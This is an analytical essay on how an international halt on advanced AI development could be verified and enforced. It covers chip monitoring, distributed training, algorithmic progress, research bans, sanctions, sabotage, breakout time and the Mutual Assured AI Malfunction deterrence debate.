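*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check how countries use AI chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people and are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

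The most advanced technical check is confidential computing, a security feature of current Nvidia chips that lets one party run agreed code on another's data without seeing the data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks the approach could work at scale today for commercial models. However, its designers did not have great powers in mind, and he would not rely on it against a determined attempt by the United States or China to defeat it.

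For state secrets, Harack proposes a stronger version, which is still only a design. A country's chips would produce a cryptographic fingerprint of each job, which identifies the data without revealing it. The country would later bring the data to a neutral data centre guarded by both sides. The fingerprint would show whether the data matched the job, and software agreed on by both sides would report only whether the job had followed the rules.

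| Check | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Available | Countries must let inspectors in |
| Satellite images | In use for large sites | Small sites look ordinary |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Available | Depends on how loyal the staff are |
| Confidential computing | Built into current Nvidia chips, with small trials | A great power might break it |
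| Slow connections between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | New training methods may need less data exchange |
| Chips that report their location | Needs more secure chips | An owner could extract the chip's secret key and fake its location |
| Devices that read data between chips | Design | Nobody can yet reliably confirm a job from this data |
| Power sensors and repeated jobs | Design | Needs computers that both sides trust |
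| Neutral data centre for secret work | Design | Needs hardware that both sides trust |

Some of the missing technology could be ready within a few years. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security features for controlling chips remotely, and expected good ones to take two to five years. They thought adding devices to chips that the authorities had already located might take one or two years.

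Researchers differ on whether an agreement could be checked today. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about what data centres compute can't be verified now but could be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably check many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Harack and colleagues assume that governments will insist on protecting military and commercial secrets, so the technology has to be good enough to replace an inspector looking at the data. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and expect physical access to make up for missing technology.

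If governments feared extinction enough to stop AI development, they might well let foreign inspectors into commercial data centres, but they would be more reluctant to open military ones. The draft treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. This would make it easier to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat would know where to hide a project. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in military facilities, and governments could follow that advice now.

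### Training spread over many small sites

Developers once needed all the chips for a training run in one place, but this is changing. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) reports that in early 2025 DeepMind researchers found a way to cut the data that sites must exchange during training by a factor of about 100. Roughly speaking, each site trains for longer on its own before it shares its updates.

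This could let a country hide a large project by splitting it between sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s divided between 20 sites with 5,000 each. If spreading out the work made training take 30% longer, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 15 days instead of 12, by the arithmetic above. A government that had decided to cheat could easily accept that delay. Each site would use 6 megawatts and look like an ordinary data centre. Harack and colleagues assume that such training will work with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that inspectors will have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

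The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips is partly a response to this problem. Chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are, so dividing them between buildings would make the project harder to find but still illegal. To match 10,000 chips with groups of 16, a state would need 625 hidden groups exchanging data over connections slow enough not to attract attention.

Spreading a project across more sites also creates risks for the cheater, because it requires more staff, more deliveries and more network traffic, any of which could reveal the project. If each of 20 sites had an independent 10% chance of being discovered in a year, inspectors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one, and its network connections might then lead them to the rest. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a government would hide all the sites in much the same way. The biggest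 obstacle may still be getting 100,000 chips without leaving a record, which is why Scher and Thiergart emphasize tracking chips from the factory.

### The chances of catching a covert project

Nobody has good figures for how likely a covert AI project is to be caught, or how quickly, because no agreement of this kind has been in force. The estimates by site size are judgements about how visible data centres are, and assume that intelligence services are looking for them.

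A combination of methods should do better than any one of them. If each of the six that Baker and colleagues describe missed a violation half the time, and their failures were independent, all six would miss it only once in 64 cases. But some methods would probably fail together. A government could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and foreign spies at once by employing only loyal staff and keeping them isolated. The technical checks also apply mainly to declared chips, and are little help against chips that were never registered.

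How quickly other countries can find a hidden site matters as much as whether they eventually find it. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about four months for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If other countries had a 10% chance of finding it each month, they would have about a one in three chance of doing so before the run ended. With a 50% chance each month, they would succeed 94% of the time. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a system which nearly always catches cheats within a few years could still be too slow.

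The Soviet biological weapons programme is a good reason for caution. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its work on these weapons, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

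So a great power broke a major arms treaty on an enormous scale for about fifteen years, and even a fatal accident did not expose it. This is especially worrying for whistleblower programmes. Scher and colleagues expect a secret AI project to involve many people, some of whom might talk, but Biopreparat involved far more people than an AI project would need and stayed secret until one senior scientist left the country.

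In other ways, a covert AI project would be easier to detect than a covert biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, whereas the draft treaty would put inspectors in data centres and chip factories. A weapons laboratory can grow anthrax in ordinary industrial equipment, but a large AI project needs thousands of chips that only a few factories can make. If those factories had been monitored from the start, a state would find it very hard to gather enough chips unnoticed.

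They have not been, and millions of chips are already in use. The most likely way to cheat is therefore to set some aside before the count begins. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet, but may appear as governments realise how much ASI could matter militarily. Sales records are also more useful while they are recent and most chips are still with their first owners. Governments that want the option of a halt could start collecting those records now, without agreeing to stop anything.

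## Covering research and models that already exist

Chip controls limit how many operations a developer can perform, but developers get more capability out of each operation every year as they find better methods and data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured this trend in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure to argue that their draft treaty must restrict research as well as chips.

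### How quickly the limits wear away

If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today will, after t years, take

C(t) = 10^24 / 3^t.

The compute needed to train the model falls to 10^22 FLOP, below which the draft treaty requires no approval, when 3^t = 100, so t = log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then legally train the model in a week, while today it would take those chips two years. Someone willing to break the rules could train it sooner. After one year it would take 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in eight months.

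The treaty's technical body could lower the limits to keep pace, but it would have to shrink the permitted clusters too. The 16-chip limit would fall to about five after one year and two after two years, and a single H100 would exceed it after three. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong.

These figures describe a model at the treaty's upper limit, which Scher and colleagues consider safe with the algorithms of 2025. How long a halt could last without restrictions on research depends on how much compute ASI would need, which nobody knows. If ASI would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, the requirement would fall to 10^24 in 6.3 years and to 10^22 in 10.5. If it would take only 10^25, the requirement would reach those levels in 2.1 and 6.3 years.

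Most newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 38 benchmarks on one scale and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold each year. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher looked only at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, he fitted a line to the models that had reached it with the least compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average, but he expected about 20-fold for the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and gives a best guess of tenfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower range, citing a study from 2024.

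| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 4.2 years (2.8 to 7.8) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 2.6 years (14 months to never) |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 2 years (14 months to 6.6 years) |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 18 months (10 months to 6.6 years) |

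The ranges are wide because companies often don't publish how much compute they used, so each trend line rests on a handful of models. Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress, since developers train their models to do well on them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepted that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score might fall 16- to 26-fold a year, but thought this overstated algorithmic progress. Distillation probably accounts for some of the fall. Epoch AI points out that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper to reproduce but does not give access to higher ones. So it would help a secret project match today's best models more than surpass them.

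### Whether a limit on compute would slow the research

A halt might slow algorithmic progress even without a research ban. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without some of the main innovations since 2012. Together with published estimates for other innovations, their results explained a total compute saving of less than 100-fold by 2023, whereas a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team attributes most of the difference to innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger. The most important is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In the team's experiments, it was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

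If most progress is of this kind, developers who can't enlarge their training runs will gain much less from new ideas. They will also find it harder to recognise good ideas, because these may look unimpressive at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities stop rising some time after compute stops growing.

A saving of 100-fold over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year. But Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at 10^18 FLOP or less, and the treaty's limits are at least ten thousand times higher. When they extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, they got a total saving of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take just over six years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that researchers may also have favoured methods that suit large runs because they had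 the chips for them. During a halt, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

Better training data may matter more than better model design. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares improvements in model design since GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with improvements in the text that developers train on. On a simple reading of the results, which Patel and Han call naive, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. Epoch AI also thinks data is the more likely explanation for a recent year in which capabilities rose although training compute hardly grew. If so, a ban that covered only new algorithms would miss much of the progress. The draft treaty's definition of frontier methods includes choosing and generating data, but this work is hard to distinguish from ordinary data processing.

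A 20-fold fall every year seems unlikely once training runs stop growing. But even a twofold fall each year would bring 10^24 down to 10^22 in less than seven years, and MIRI thinks a halt may have to last for decades.

### Sudden advances and other kinds of AI

Algorithmic progress sometimes comes in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of average progress. Gundlach and colleagues put the saving at about 77-fold for the larger training runs of 2017. Another advance of that size would close most of the gap between the treaty's two limits at once.

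The head of the technical body could respond to an advance by immediately lowering the limits for 30 days, but keeping them lower for longer would need the Executive Council's agreement. This works only if the technical body knows about the advance. Inspectors would see steady progress in the small training runs they monitor, but a team that made a sudden advance could keep it secret.

Methods other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) could undermine the limits completely. Scher and colleagues mention systems modelled on the brain, evolutionary algorithms and the older approach of writing explicit rules. They expect such methods to need far less compute, so a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop them. People learn from much less data than current AI systems do, which suggests that more efficient methods exist. So far, no alternative has come close to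 deep learning as a route to general AI. The draft treaty lets the technical body extend the research ban to other approaches if they start to look promising, because a ban on machine learning research alone would give researchers an incentive to switch.

### What the research ban covers

The draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict methods for training outside monitored sites, better ways of making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Chips matter because, according to Scher and Thiergart, a given sum buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before.

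Officials would sort restricted research into controlled work, which governments must monitor, and banned work, which they must prevent. Nobody could fund, host, teach or publish banned research. The rules would still apply if a company in one country employed someone in a second to use chips in a third. Researchers who made a forbidden discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel.

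Work on particular applications would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. The draft's examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks. It will sometimes be hard to tell whether research advances general abilities, particularly alignment research. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots more useful. A strict ban could therefore delay some of the alignment research that a halt is supposed to allow time for.

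Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. They counted 2,708 contributors to six well-known models and put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, of whom a few hundred may be critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Many millions have some technical knowledge of AI, but governments would not try to track them all.

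American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighbouring fields, and the interviewee's own government could supervise. The officials would track where these people work and place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum, and employers could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them.

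In training runs that need approval, developers could use only methods on an official list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of banned research. This would catch careless developers and companies that wanted to profit from a discovery, but a secret project would use its new methods only in undeclared runs.

These checks are less developed than the ones for chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and ordinary intelligence work. Scher says some are not ready to use and others may turn out to be undesirable.

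### What nuclear secrecy achieved

The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It makes information about making nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. American officials still decide case by case what falls under the rule, and the draft treaty would give its technical body a similar job. In 1979, the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech.

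Controlling nuclear materials probably did more to slow the spread of nuclear weapons than secrecy did. Spies helped the Soviet Union build the bomb it tested in 1949. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists without access to secret information to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design in about three years. But however good its design, a country still needs a minimum amount of enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb.

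Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI chips. Every improvement in algorithms reduces the amount of hardware that a cheater needs, so preventing cheating would depend more on secrecy than it did with nuclear weapons. Secrecy would also be harder, because researchers have already published most of the basic methods. The ban could not withdraw these, but it could slow the discovery and spread of new ones. Companies also have unpublished methods that a secret project could steal, and Barnett and Scher list how to protect them as an open research question.

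Other precedents are mixed. The United States treated encryption as a military technology until 1996, but strong encryption software still spread around the world. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre kept former weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar centre might work for AI researchers who lose their jobs. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. This suggests that scientists will sometimes accept limits if they share the fear behind them, but AI researchers are much more divided about the danger.

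### Objections to the ban

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". A ban on teaching and publishing would reach into universities, and American courts might well strike down parts of it. Researchers would also be unsure what was allowed, because officials could outlaw a legal project at short notice. A government with powers to track and question researchers could also use them against its critics.

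Scher and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse, because if research continued, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers or abandon the halt. This argument is good when applied to a long halt but weak for a short one. If the compute requirement falls threefold each year, it drops by a factor of only 1.7 in six months, and a modest safety margin would cover that. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions for a halt of more than a few months.

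The ban may also be impossible to enforce fully. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but admit that a few researchers with common hardware would be harder to find. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that states which keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of secret research programmes.

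However, a ban could be useful even if it didn't stop every researcher. Most researchers want a legal job and recognition for their work, and those who continued in secret could not learn from each other's publications or test their ideas in large training runs. If a ban cut the yearly saving in compute from threefold to 1.3-fold, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take more than 17 years instead of four. Nobody has evidence for how large the effect would be.

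### Models that people can already download

A halt would leave many capable models in circulation. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and companies had released the weights of many of them. According to Barnett, the best open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive, and they can run on a few chips. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would therefore not stop people from using models they had already downloaded.

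The treaty doesn't try to recall existing models, but it limits their further training to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. This would make it harder to turn an old model into a much stronger one, although 16 hidden H100s could reach the limit in ten weeks. The limit would do little to prevent misuse, because anyone could make changes using less than 10^22 FLOP without approval, and removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less than that.

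Models that companies have kept private are easier to control, but a government could not prove to its rivals that it had destroyed one. Developers train on many chips at once and save many intermediate versions, so copies exist in many places. A developer could also secretly keep a copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that it is much safer never to train a dangerous model.

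### More inference and AI researchers

Existing models can also become more capable without further training. Reasoning models, for instance, work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved capability as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Better algorithms are also making inference more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that, for open-weight models, they cut the price of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions about threefold a year.

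The draft treaty covers this only partly. According to its explanatory notes, the research ban must include inference algorithms, but the article names only training methods, and the definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques such as prompting that don't change a model's weights. Developers could probably keep improving how models use tools or divide work among many copies. But if dangerous results required very large amounts of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those.

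If a model were dangerous to run at all, authorities would have to control inference directly. Barnett describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could look for forbidden tasks, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. Many AI companies already screen their services for forbidden tasks, but they can't screen a model that somebody runs at home. Governments would have to find and monitor every cluster that could run the dangerous model, including those below the 16-chip limit, and Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult.

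The same problem arises with models that can do AI research. Interviews and employment records are of little use if a few people can direct thousands of AI systems doing research on rented or hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that automated research could also make algorithms improve much faster, which would shorten all the times calculated above. Epoch AI leans towards thinking that a shortage of training compute would prevent a runaway acceleration, but does not rule one out.

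The draft treaty would require governments to prevent banned research whoever or whatever carried it out, so it legally covers research done by AI systems. But its chip checks are mainly designed to detect training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance ASI much through inference alone. They wanted the halt to begin before that changed, and said that controls introduced later would have to be more invasive. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of the research at leading companies. Inspectors can still monitor a company that keeps such a system on its own servers, but if the company released the weights, they would have to monitor everyone with enough chips to run the system.

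## What would be done to those who break the halt

A country can break a halt secretly or openly. Inspections and intelligence work are meant to find secret violators, but they can't stop a government that expels the inspectors and announces that it will build ASI. Other countries could then only bargain with it, pressure it or use force. A secret violator faces the same responses once others catch it, unless it stops.

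### How the draft treaty would handle a suspected violation

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a country that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation. The suspect would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If doubts remained, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search vehicles leaving it. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

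Inspectors could therefore enter a site about a week after the first complaint. But the Council must approve a challenge inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could presumably block an inspection of its own sites. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors and need not accept more than 20 such visits a year. The procedure would probably work best against smaller countries, while the United States and China would probably rely mainly on their own intelligence services to watch each other.

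### From diplomacy to air strikes

Diplomacy can start the same day and requires few resources. It may be enough if a company has broken the rules without its government's knowledge, or if the government only wanted to see what it could get away with. A government that expects ASI to make it the dominant power is unlikely to stop just because other governments protest.

The next step is sanctions, such as trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. Governments can impose these within days, but sanctions usually take years to change a country's policy, if they ever do. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran accepted strict limits only in 2015. North Korea expelled international inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The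 Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the test, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. Sanctions are most credible against countries that trade heavily with the coalition and have no powerful protector. They are less credible against the United States or China, because cutting off either would badly hurt the countries that did so.

The coalition could also stop supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to a violator, as the draft treaty would do from the start with countries outside the agreement. New supplies would stop immediately, but chips the country already has would keep working for years. The threat is least credible against China, which makes some of its own chips.

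Sabotage can work faster if the attacker has prepared it. The United States and Israel reportedly developed the best-known example together: Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on using the threat of sabotage to deter AI development, says that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack on AI might do no better, because developers watch their training runs closely and would probably notice interference and restart from a saved version. If a worm began to destroy chips, they could switch off the power before it reached all of them. Sabotage is a credible threat even against a great power, because the attacker can deny responsibility, but it is more likely to delay a project than to end it.

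Military strikes are the quickest way to destroy a large data centre. The threat of them is most credible against a country that has no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq then expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, and other governments learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer.

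Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026, Iran was still refusing to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, visit that plant or any of the bombed sites. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the IAEA did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

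So in both countries force destroyed buildings quickly, but afterwards outsiders knew less about what remained. This would be a serious problem with AI, because a government can move chips in ordinary lorries and copy a model's weights to another site before a strike. After bombing one data centre, the coalition might have to look for a smaller, better hidden project whose staff now expected an attack.

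The draft treaty calls sabotage, seizures of chips and military strikes "Protective Actions". Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build ASI could take them without the Council's prior permission. Except in emergencies, it would have to try milder measures before using force. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would later review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

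Scher and colleagues say that many agreements leave such threats unstated, but that stating them strengthens deterrence. They base the right to attack on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers do not accept that it allows a country to strike first against a more distant threat. A country outside the treaty would not be bound by the promise not to retaliate. A later review can't undo an attack based on a mistake. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq after wrongly claiming that it had weapons of mass destruction.

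### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long an actor needs to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to break an agreement. For Iran, officials usually measure it as the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, although building the bomb would take longer. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials estimated two to three months. The deal extended this to about a year by removing roughly two-thirds of Iran's installed centrifuges and limiting its stock of enriched uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded the limits, and in early 2023 a senior American official estimated breakout time at about 12 days. Since the 2025 strikes, outsiders have been unable to estimate it reliably because inspectors can't check what survived.

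A year gave other countries time to notice a violation, agree on a response and carry it out. An AI halt would have to meet the same condition:

detection time + decision time + time for effective action < breakout time.

"Effective" means that the action actually stops the project. Sanctions that begin on time but take five years to work do not count.

Suppose that training ASI would take 10^27 FLOP and a government seized a data centre with 100,000 H100s. A single training run would take about four months. If other countries needed one month to find out and another to agree on a response, they would have two months left to stop the run. If the violation were open, they would have three, because they would know about it from the start. But with a million chips the run would take only 12 days, so they would need to have their plans and forces ready in advance. The first attempt might well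 fail, which would give them more time.

The steps compare roughly as follows:

| Step | Time to take effect | If breakout takes four months | If breakout takes ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Days to years | Works only if the violator is willing to stop | Leaves time for long negotiations |
| Sanctions | Usually years | Too slow | May work |
| Denial of chips | Years | Too slow | Probably the strongest peaceful measure |
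| Sabotage | Hours to weeks, if prepared | Buys some time | Can slow rebuilding |
| Military strikes | Hours to days, if prepared | Can stop a project at a known site | A last resort |

If the breakout time is short, only sabotage and strikes act quickly enough against a determined violator. Governments could lengthen it by dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to build the means to develop ASI. They admit that their plan, which keeps existing chips running, may leave too little time to respond. They chose it because letting people keep using today's AI makes the treaty easier to accept, and because they are optimistic that good verification and a firm will to enforce it would be enough.

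Leaving AI chips in use instead of dismantling them makes the halt depend heavily on governments' will to enforce it. They would have to stay ready to act within weeks, perhaps for decades, even after many years without a serious violation. Dismantling the chips would give governments time to hesitate and argue. However, far fewer countries would probably agree to it, since they would lose AI services that their economies already used. It would also make hidden chips more valuable, because nobody else would have many.

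There are compromises between these two plans. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install devices in each other's clusters that let either country permanently disable the other's chips. Alternatively, new chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. A third option is to put important data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. None of these would lengthen breakout time much while the chips were running, but they would let governments act effectively almost at once, without having to bomb anything. Scher and colleagues left them out of the draft to keep its deterrent measures to a minimum, and the first two need secure hardware that does not exist yet.

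The draft also tries to prevent a sudden exit. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, and North Korea claimed in 2003 that one day was enough because it had already given most of its notice in 1993. A government leaving to build ASI would be very unlikely to give up its chips first. But its refusal would be a clear warning, and the draft would still allow members to attack its AI projects after it left.

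### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might try to stop each other's AI projects even without a treaty. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that no great power would let a rival build an ASI that could dominate it or escape everyone's control. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, which would discourage both from racing. An attacker would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities.

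The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side starts a nuclear war because the other could still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the difference. In a nuclear stand-off, a first strike pays only if the value of winning is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If D is 100 and I is 1, then V* is about 12 when the strike has a 90% chance of success but 910 when it has a 10% chance. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make attacking much less attractive. In the model, the loser of an AI race has no such weapons, because a winner that controls its AI dominates it in every field. If the winner loses control, the loser suffers the same disaster. MAIM therefore relies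 on stopping a project before it succeeds.

Deterrence requires each side to see what the other is doing, be able to disrupt it, and make clear what it will not tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the first two conditions hold today. Security at most AI companies is weak enough for a well-resourced state to spy on them, and their data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily.

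The conditions MAIM depends on may not last. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous models but poor enough to let rival states watch and sabotage the projects. Governments have obvious reasons to want better security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks US AI infrastructure. If this policy succeeded, it would deter the sabotage that MAIM needs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to both covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

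MIRI's main criticism concerns the red line, the activity that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks proposes to draw it at AI research done by thousands of AI systems without human involvement. But companies automate their research gradually, so a country could approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model can do, and a foreign government knows less than they do. If fully automated research then led to ASI quickly, rivals might not have time to respond. They could demand inspections, but it's hard to back that demand with a credible threat if they can't detect violations without inspections.

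Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of fully automated research and ASI. They add that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid with one. Minor sabotage could also show a rival where the line is. These are reasonable points, but the power grid is an easier case because an attack on it is obvious, whereas each small advance in AI has commercial uses and looks much like the one before.

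The critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. MIRI's essay describes war games in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued more slowly. Even missile strikes had not yet stopped AI development in any game its author had seen, although he had seen only a few. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, argued that a country is about as badly off if it gives up a project as if a rival destroys it. If so, the country might as well continue and take the risk.

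Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent ASI. A country that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger measures. They expect few countries to go that far. They see MAIM as a way to delay ASI for some years while states build a more stable system with verification. The delay would help prevent extinction only if states used it to build that system.

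In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimated how likely this kind of deterrence is to affect the United States. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had ASI. If so, he thought it 60% likely that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then 60% likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together these give about 25%. The individual figures are guesses, but all three conditions would have to hold for the deterrence to work. A delay of six months would also be much shorter than the halt MIRI thinks may be necessary.

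MIRI would draw the red lines earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because satellites and inspectors can monitor these more easily than a model's abilities. Barnett and Scher suggest that rivals could also let each other watch their projects, as the Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly over each other's territory. Rivals could dismantle data centres and chip factories to lengthen breakout time, much as the great powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. With some of these changes, MAIM would be "similar to a global Off Switch".

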